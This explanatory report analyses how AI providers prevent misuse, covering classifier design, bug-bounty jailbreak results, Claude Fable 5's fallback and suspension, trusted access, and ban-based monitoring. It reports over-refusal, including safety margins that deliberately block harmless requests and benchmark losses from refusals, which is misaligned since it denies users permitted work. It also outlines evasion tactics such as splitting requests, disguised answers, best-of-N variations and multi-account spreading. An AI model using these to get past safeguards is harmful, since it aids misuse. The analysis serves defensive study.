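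In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

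Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. The release example leaves out this kind of risk. If a rival will publish a similar model within the year, the provider can delay the harm by waiting but cannot prevent it.

The timing of a pause matters too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast to develop AI, finds that pausing for safety research first is best if that research is equally productive at every stage and its results keep their full value for later models. Otherwise a later pause may be better, because stronger models can make the research more productive and old findings may not apply to new systems. But waiting leaves the dangers of the earlier stages unreduced.

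*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, an economics paper, concludes that the general argument for flexibility holds more widely than many had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

### Blocking can also cause irreversible losses

The $5 cost of a wrong block applies only if the user suffers no more than a minor inconvenience. If a refusal delays a medicine, patients may die before it arrives. If it stops an engineer from repairing a security flaw, an attacker may use the flaw to copy data, and nobody can recover the copies.

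The formula can include such losses in *B*. Suppose every wrongly blocked user is a security engineer, and each refusal creates a 1 percent chance of a $1 million break-in. Then *B* is $10,000, and the threshold for a $10 million misuse with no recovery rises from 0.00005 percent to about 0.1 percent. A request flagged by the classifier in the earlier example has a 0.095 percent chance of being misuse, which is now just below the threshold. Blocking 1,050 engineers would cause about $10.5 million in expected losses to prevent one $10 million loss.

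Commey shows how withholding a whole model can also put defenders at a disadvantage. His baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers who cannot get the model take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, while defenders take about 1.43 years. On these assumptions, about 61 percent of the attackers would have a substitute after a year, but only 50 percent of the defenders. Immediate release would therefore give access to the remaining 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders.

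This does not mean that release is better, because opportunistic attackers, who could not have found a substitute on their own, gain nearly the full benefit of the model. Commey also separately counts the losses that persist because nobody can recall copied weights. He compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

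One of the four gives selected defenders the model before everyone else. The head start works only if the defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and the release follows a year later, Commey's formula gives them about a 64 percent chance of success. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another model of release decisions, warns that a laboratory may choose too short a head start because the laboratory itself bears the losses from the delay.

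### Information that is available elsewhere

Blocking an answer prevents little harm if the user can find the same information in a textbook or through another model. *L* should therefore include only the extra harm the answer makes possible. If a malicious user's chance of success without the answer is already 90 percent of his chance with it, *L* falls from $10 million to $1 million.

That reduction has to be very large to change the decision. At $5 per wrong block, the provider should still act on the classifier's flags unless *L* is below about $5,300. A $10 million loss would fall that far only if other sources gave the user more than 99.9 percent of the same chance. The objection is therefore strong when the user could quickly find the same instructions elsewhere, but weak when they could find only scattered parts. It is also stronger when a wrong block costs an honest user much more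 than $5.

Commey adds that a substitute has to be adequate for the task. Another model may be just as good at finding software flaws but much worse at breaking into a network. Even an adequate substitute takes time to obtain, and defenders can use that time to repair the flaws.

### When nobody knows the probability

A provider may have no reliable estimate of *p* for rare and catastrophic misuse. Random audits cannot provide one at the rates that matter, because experts would have to read about 6 million random requests and find no misuse to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below the 0.00005 percent threshold.

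The provider may still be able to decide if it can agree on a plausible range for the probability of misuse. Suppose experts put the probability that a flagged request is misuse between 0.01 and 1 percent. If the loss is $10 million, the whole range lies above the threshold, so the provider should block without settling on a figure. If the loss is $100, the whole range lies below the threshold, even with no recovery. A better estimate could change the decision only for losses in between, such as $5,000, where the threshold is 0.1 percent.

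### Precaution

Many environmental laws and treaties address this uncertainty with a precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement, says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Like OpenAI's criterion, it joins two different properties with "or".

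In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. He argues that if a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. If a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of such losses.

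Keeping an option open often means acting before the evidence is complete. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) calls this "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". For an AI provider, acting first would mean starting with strict limits and loosening them as evidence of safety arrived.

Precaution gives less guidance when both choices carry irreversible risks. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions and cannot easily reverse the warming. A provider that refused to take any irreversible risk could not answer a vaccine researcher, because she might be lying, and could not turn her away, because the delay might lead to deaths. It would have to compare the probability and severity of the two harms, as the blocking rule does.

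Sunstein also doubts that irreversibility means much unless someone defines it. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in a sense, even an afternoon spent playing tennis instead of working. He thinks people who stress irreversibility usually mean one of two things. Some mean that society should pay to keep its options open, which fits climate change. Others mean that a loss, such as the extinction of a species, is different in kind from anything that might replace it. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier situation, or when whatever can be done is not enough.

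A fake intimate image causes a loss of this second kind. The victim may receive money, but it does not restore her privacy, and any dollar figure for *L* would be somewhat arbitrary. The provider hardly needs one, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. *B* is therefore close to zero, and so is the threshold for any substantial *L*.

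## Checks before an AI model answers

A provider that cannot take back a dangerous answer has to stop it before the user reads it. The provider can train the model to refuse, run classifiers on the request and the answer, pass the request to a weaker model, or hold the request for human review. Some of these controls, however, act only after the user has seen part of the answer.

| Control | What it examines | Delay for an honest user | What the user may already have |
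|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, as the model reads it | None | Anything the model wrote before refusing |
| Input classifier | The request | A moment before the answer starts | Nothing |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | Very little if the text appears while the check runs | Everything shown before the stop |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Whatever the classifier that triggers it examines | The time the second model needs | The weaker model's answer |
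| Human review | The request and perhaps the account's history | Minutes to days | Nothing |

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for declining dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. This needs no second system and adds no delay, but it relies on the model's own judgment, so a user who convinces the model that a dangerous question is harmless gets past the check.

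In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well refusal training resists jailbreaks. They assembled disguised requests for help with chemical weapons and kept only those that worked on a model without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refusal training, still gave harmful answers to 86 percent of them. Adding classifiers reduced this to below 5 percent. The test left out undisguised requests, which refusal training presumably handles much better.

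### How the classifiers work

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask about. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers translate, reword and disguise them to add variety. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to wait for reports of real harm to get training data. If a new danger appears, the company can add an entry to the list and generate more examples.

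An input classifier reads the request before the main model starts, so it can stop an exchange before the user receives anything. But some requests look harmless until the model answers them. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

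Sharma and colleagues compared these layers on a sample of requests from human testers. A model without safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14 percent. An input classifier cut the rate to 2 percent, and an output classifier cut it further to 0.5 percent. Even the model without safeguards had a low rate, probably because the testers had reworded many questions so heavily that the answers were no longer dangerous.

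### What a stopped answer has already given away

When a classifier stops an answer midway, the user keeps whatever is already on the screen, so the order of the text matters. Stopping an explanation before the dangerous step prevents most of the harm, but if the first line names the key ingredient, the user already has it when the answer stops.

An error in Anthropic's own test also let text through. The output classifier flagged one participant's answers, but the software around it kept sending up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, which made it look as if the participant had beaten the classifiers completely.

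A provider can reduce such leaks by delaying text slightly. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 128 tokens would delay the answer by about two and a half seconds, and the classifier could judge that much more text before anyone read it. Holding back the whole answer until the model has finished would be safer, but the user might wait a minute for a long one. For Sharma and colleagues, a usable product had to show text as the model wrote it.

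Users can also combine fragments from several attempts. When the researchers pooled each tester's best results, the most successful tester had fully detailed answers to six of ten dangerous questions.

### The 2025 test

Those testers took part in a bug bounty. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

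Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur needs reliable help with almost every step of making a weapon. Suppose a process has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, in line with the best tester's results. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6 percent. The real chance is probably higher, because a trick that works on one question often works on the next, and an attacker can retry or look elsewhere for a missing step.

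The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44 percent of the ordinary requests on Claude's website, too many for any provider to accept in a product. The researchers then built a more selective version for chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The evidence for this version's robustness comes from automated tests, because the human testers had attacked only the prototype.

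### A cheaper version in 2026

Further testing found two weaknesses in the design. Users could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not seen the question. Such tricks also made the model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another lowered it to 32 percent.

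In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed 50 percent more computing than the older pair of classifiers, so they put a lighter check in front of it that passed on only suspicious-looking exchanges. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal signals as it writes. The probe needs almost no computing and passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic. It averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer, but this makes it react slightly later.

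In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
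| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. If the older system added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, as it did in 2025, the final version would add less than 1 percent.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours. At the success rate of the two-stage check without the probe, they would have found one or two in the same number of attempts, so the result does not show that the probe made the system harder to break. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage check, using automated tools and considerable effort. Bounty participants had found none, so the bounty results understated what skilled attackers could do.

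The new system's final refusal rate was 0.05 percent of requests, about a third lower than the older design's 0.073 percent, measured the same way. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the 0.05 percent with a 2025 figure of 0.38 percent, but that figure counted conversations, which can contain many requests. The false positive rate was at most 0.05 percent, because that figure also includes any real misuse the system caught.

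### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in its most capable class, Mythos. Anthropic extended its classifiers to cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detects such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

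Fallback makes a false positive less harmful, because an honest user still gets a fairly good answer. Under the blocking rule, a provider can therefore justify intervening on weaker suspicion. Anthropic did so by widening its "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin catches some misuse that the classifier underrates. It also limits what small jailbreaks can do, because a trick that shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly gives access only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

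A later post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as breaking into a network to test its defences. They also block many low-risk requests as part of the safety margin, including searches for flaws that other tools can already find. They are supposed to allow plainly defensive work, such as debugging and installing fixes, but sometimes block that too.

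The classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone who asked for recipes would almost never see a fallback, while a biologist would see one nearly every time.

Anthropic's bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. By the same calculation as for failed red-team attempts, this is consistent with about one success every 330 hours, and a determined group could put in that many hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. This is worrying because serious attackers may have months.

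Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. This strategy makes sense against a criminal who needs help with hundreds of break-ins, but less sense against someone who needs only a handful of answers about a pathogen.

### The suspension of June 12

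Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government placed it and Mythos 5, its less restricted version, under export controls. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

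Anthropic argues that the report revealed no dangerous new ability. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion but agreed to block the technique anyway. Its new classifier stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends the requests to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's tests are right, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the change added little protection. But the new classifier flags routine coding and debugging more often.

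The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier. By then, honest users had been without access for almost three weeks.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took the jailbreaks as proof that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. Both claims can be true, because a narrow jailbreak gets past the classifier without giving an attacker much help.

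### Complaints and narrower filters

Users had previously complained that Anthropic's filters refused harmless requests. At the launch of Fable 5, an Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that this would probably happen again at first.

The restrictions also made it harder for independent researchers to measure the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when testers counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8 percent of those it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 completed 17.6 percent of those the safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate of 22.0 percent implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of the tasks.

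*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, made a different complaint, that Anthropic was altering the model's behaviour on questions about AI research without telling the user. Someone who receives a notice can rephrase the question or use another model, but a researcher who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it. However, notices also show attackers which attempts have failed. Within two days Anthropic had switched to a classifier for these questions, as in the other fields. Interconnects welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

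When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user abilities not available elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

Anthropic announced the first large relaxation of these limits on August 7. It had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology.

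Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool intervene about 60 percent less often per session with the new version of the model than with the previous one. The model may now look for software flaws, though it still may not write code to exploit them, so part of the drop comes from a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate classifier. Engineers who break into networks with the owner's permission still get a weaker model.

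### Holding requests for review

A provider could hold doubtful requests until a person has reviewed them. If it receives 100 million requests a day and its classifiers flag 0.05 percent of them, people would have to review 50,000 requests. At five minutes each, that would take about 4,200 hours, a day's work for more than 500 people. Most of those reviewers would also need to understand virology or computer security. Holding requests is therefore practical only when there are few of them, or when the user can wait, as with a laboratory planning an experiment for next month.

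Even an expert reviewer often cannot tell a vaccine developer's questions from an attacker's. Anthropic makes the same point about security testing, where the difference from an attack is who is doing the work and who authorised it. A provider can check this once for each user instead of guessing at every request.

### Trusted access

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that a provider blocks for everyone else. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. At launch, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software, chosen in consultation with the US government. It planned separate access for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep those on cybersecurity. Unlocking only some fields for each user limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person.

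For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set up two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme initially offered only weaker models with reduced safeguards, and Mythos models were to follow. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations.

OpenAI runs a similar programme for the life sciences. Applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply for their organisation, and their research purpose must fit the institution's mission. An earlier scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for selected institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI, which also considered their biosafety and security controls. In describing that scheme, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI also has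 a cybersecurity programme. Liu, who enrolled in it, compares it to Anthropic's in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

Vetting users can make misuse much less likely. Suppose one biology request in a million is malicious, and a programme accepts 90 percent of honest applicants but only 1 percent of malicious ones. If each accepted user sends as many requests as before, about one in 90 million of their requests would be malicious. If each malicious request causes $10 million in harm, the expected harm per request falls from $10 to about 11 cents.

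The 1 percent is the doubtful figure in this example. An amateur with a false name may be easy to reject, but a scientist in a state weapons programme could have a real degree, a real employer and a plausible research plan. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic also says that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

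Vetting also cannot establish intent, which is the main limit of a bank's identity checks. An approved researcher may later decide to misuse the model, or a thief may steal the researcher's password. A provider that approves a whole institution also relies on it to choose and supervise its staff. Vetting excludes some honest people, such as an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign university, who may have trouble proving an affiliation or may live in an ineligible country.

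### How card networks vet merchants

Card networks also vet some of their users. Before a merchant can accept cards, an acquirer checks who owns it, what it sells and whether it is financially sound. The acquirer has its own reason to be careful, because it must usually cover chargebacks that the merchant cannot pay. If a travel agency takes $100,000 in bookings and collapses before anyone travels, the acquirer may owe nearly all of that to the customers' banks.

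An acquirer that has doubts about a merchant can still accept it and hold back part of its takings as a reserve. A reserve of, say, 10 percent would cover the first $10,000 of the agency's refunds. The acquirer can also watch for disputes and close the account if there are too many. Vetting mistakes usually show up within months and cost a limited amount, so acquirers can accept merchants they know little about.

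An AI provider that approves the wrong laboratory has no such protection. It could demand a deposit, but keeping the money would not undo the disclosure, and there would be no disputes to reveal the mistake. The provider therefore has to learn more about an applicant than an acquirer does before granting access, and it has to keep monitoring the users it approves.

### Pausing the release of a whole model

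On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones), which applies prevention to a whole model. Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Dario Amodei wrote in a passage quoted by Johnson. The pause had already delayed some launches, and Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

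The release pause, which keeps existing models from the public, is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model, which postpones a new capability. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay does not affect the models already on sale.

In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice in a similar situation, releasing Fable 5 early behind very broad filters. Broad filters provide a wide safety margin, which works as long as attackers can shift the classifier's judgement only a little. It does not help against a universal jailbreak, which gets past the margin and everything behind it. Such a jailbreak is worth more to an attacker when the model is more capable, so classifiers that were good enough for Fable 5 may not be for its successors.

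No jailbreak can extract an answer from a model the public cannot reach. But pausing a new model's release amounts to a false positive for every honest user, including the defenders and biologists it might have helped, unless Anthropic gives some of them trusted access. The pause also does not stop thieves from copying the model's weights from Anthropic's computers. One purpose of the training delay is to improve the security of those weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

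Anthropic set no end date for the release pause and will itself judge when the classifiers are good enough. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal AI centre decide when developers must pause.

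## What monitoring and account bans can do after an answer is out

When a dangerous answer gets past the checks, the provider can still stop the user from getting more. Whether that prevents the harm depends on how many answers the user still needs. A novice trying to make a weapon may need hundreds over several months, whereas someone who wants a fake intimate image needs only one.

### Greenblatt's calculation

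Ryan Greenblatt argues for late detection in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. He imagines a small group of aspiring bioterrorists who are not experts. Without help they would get stuck on one practical problem after another, so they would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which Greenblatt puts at hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries to the model. The provider can miss most of these queries, because detecting one is enough to ban the user.

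Suppose the group needs 100 answers and the provider has a 5 percent chance of detecting each query. If the detections are independent, the provider has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, chance of catching the group, and the first detection comes on average at the 20th query.

The result changes if the ban takes time. Let *q* be the chance of detecting each query, *n* the number of answers the user needs, and *k* the number of answers the user can still get between the flag and the ban. Then

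chance of catching the user in time = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

The table uses a *q* of 5 percent.

| Answers needed | Answers between flag and ban | Chance of catching the user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 50 | 92% |
| 30 | 0 | 79% |
| 10 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

For a single answer, even the 5 percent is too generous. A review that happens after the user has received the answer may identify the user, but it can't prevent the disclosure.

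Only much better detection can make up for a shorter series. To keep the 99.4 percent chance, the provider would have to detect 40 percent of queries if the user needed ten answers, and 99.4 percent if the user needed one. In the second case, it would also have to detect the query before answering, as a blocking classifier does. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might help a bioterrorist in as few as 1 to 30 queries, perhaps by supplying an unusually good idea or pointing to the best source online. He doubts that this would help much, but says his argument may depend on whether it would.

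The provider has to detect 5 percent of queries while reading very few conversations. In Greenblatt's example, experts read only the 0.1 percent of queries that look most suspicious. He would offer biology through a separate model, for which users would have to submit a passport and might pay five times the usual price. Several monitoring models would check the traffic, and some would receive only the request or only the answer, because a jailbreak that works on one monitor may not work on another. To test the system, a red team would try to send about 50 varied requests about bioterrorism, and the provider should be very likely to catch the team.

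### How attackers can beat the odds

The 99.4 percent figure is right only if each query is an independent chance to catch the user. But a jailbreak that hides the first query from the monitor will probably hide the next ones too. Suppose half of all attackers have a method that the monitor never detects, and the monitor detects 10 percent of queries from the other half. The average detection rate is still 5 percent per query, but the provider catches only about half of the attackers, even if each sends 100 queries.

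Large numbers of attackers are a problem even if the misses are independent. If 200 people each need 100 answers, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of them gets all 100. Greenblatt would treat the first cases as a warning. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the model, the provider would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. If the 200 people tried one after another, there would be about a 98 percent chance of catching all of the first four. If they all started in the same month, the warning might come too late.

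A user can also spread the work over several accounts. Suppose he sends 100 queries and a monitor detects 5 percent of them. If the provider cannot tell that the accounts belong to one person, he loses about five accounts but still gets all his answers. That loss is a serious obstacle if each account requires a passport, but a minor one if each requires only an email address.

If the user instead sends 25 queries to each of four providers with equally good monitoring, each provider has a 72 percent chance of catching him. The chance that at least one catches him is still 99.4 percent, but a ban by one provider doesn't stop him from using the other three. For this reason, de Mello Barreto (2025) argues in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* for a central reporting system that would alert other developers.

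Some providers already warn each other informally. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then found and removed an account that was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens.

### The Clymer safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much time an attacker loses to the safeguards, rather than relying on a single detection rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a set limit. This one is for a hypothetical provider and covers novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices are defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

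The provider first measures how long it takes to evade its safeguards. Experts write a representative set of dangerous requests, and each member of a red team tries to get as many answered as possible. The provider then plots the number of answers against the time spent. Banned testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts, so the provider lets them continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how large that penalty should be.

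Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early version of its classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they each needed at least three more hours to get the last one.

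The next step is the time-cost curve, which shows a novice's chance of success after a given time. Let *p*₀(*t*) be the chance after *t* days without AI, *p*₁(*t*) the chance with an unprotected model, and *p*₂(*t*) the chance with a model that has safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards delay the novice without changing what he eventually learns. If *r* answers would take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

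*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Finally, experts estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying. If *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time they spend, *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one, the expected yearly damage with safeguards is

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The expected damage without AI, *R*₀, has the same formula with *p*₀ in place of *p*₂. The harm that the model adds is *R*₂ − *R*₀. The formula for *R*₀ is printed with *p*₁, but this must be a slip, because *p*₀ fits the paper's definitions and *p*₁ does not. With *p*₁, a model with safeguards could never appear to add risk, however weak the safeguards were.

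Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage, and each has a 1 percent chance of success without AI. An unprotected model raises that chance to 10 percent for anyone who spends the 20 days needed to get 100 answers, and six of the ten are willing to do so. Safeguards add 60 days, and only one of the ten is willing to spend 80.

| | Attempts with a 10% chance | Attempts with a 1% chance | Expected damage per year | Added by the model |
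|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 10 | $100 million | |
| Unprotected model | 6 | 4 | $640 million | $540 million |
| Model with safeguards | 1 | 9 | $190 million | $90 million |

The safeguards prevent five-sixths of the added damage in this example, although anyone with enough patience can still get every answer.

A new jailbreak could remove the 60-day delay overnight, so the provider keeps testing its safeguards after release. Under the safety case, if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the provider has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

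Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to turn the answers into an attack. A provider that took a month to respond would therefore have up to two months to notice the problem.

The three-month figure depends entirely on the illustrative numbers used in the simulation. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily. They also assume that a published jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt an attack, which may be optimistic.

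They acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would be too slow. They leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

### How quickly a provider can repair its safeguards

Response latency is the time a provider needs to notice a failing safeguard and repair it or restrict access. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, the fix might take weeks or months.

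Anthropic tested this kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise. It had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks in the first half of the data and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of a set of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

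With repairs this fast, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The gaps would seriously disrupt a project that needed advice every few days, but would be less of an obstacle to someone who had saved up 50 questions for the day a jailbreak appeared.

Anthropic considered the second kind of user less dangerous because it expected non-experts to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. But it was not certain, since a user might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

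### Offline monitoring and the 30-day rule

Offline monitoring means reviewing stored requests and answers after the user has received the answers. It can use larger and slower classifiers than a check that has to keep up with the conversation, and it can compare many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on one request in the hope that one will work. Comparing these requests exposes a suspicious pattern that a single variation may not show.

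Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company looks for patterns that span more than one exchange. A model summarises each exchange, then analyses the summaries to see what an account is doing overall. Investigators also look for sudden jumps in an account's activity and follow hacker forums.

Monitoring after an answer is out requires stored conversations, but Anthropic had agreed not to keep any for some business customers. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering that arrangement for the new models and began keeping the requests they receive and the answers they give for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a log that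 they cannot alter records each access.

A 30-day retention period is short compared with how long the projects that worry Anthropic most can last. If someone sends 60 requests spread evenly over 90 days, the company never holds more than about 20 of them at once. It can keep flagged conversations longer, up to two years for the text and seven years for the classifiers' scores, according to an Anthropic help page. These records could help investigators connect a new suspicion with an old one.

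Many businesses disliked the rule. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis by the technology research firm Forrester, pointed out that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated and that they could not opt out.

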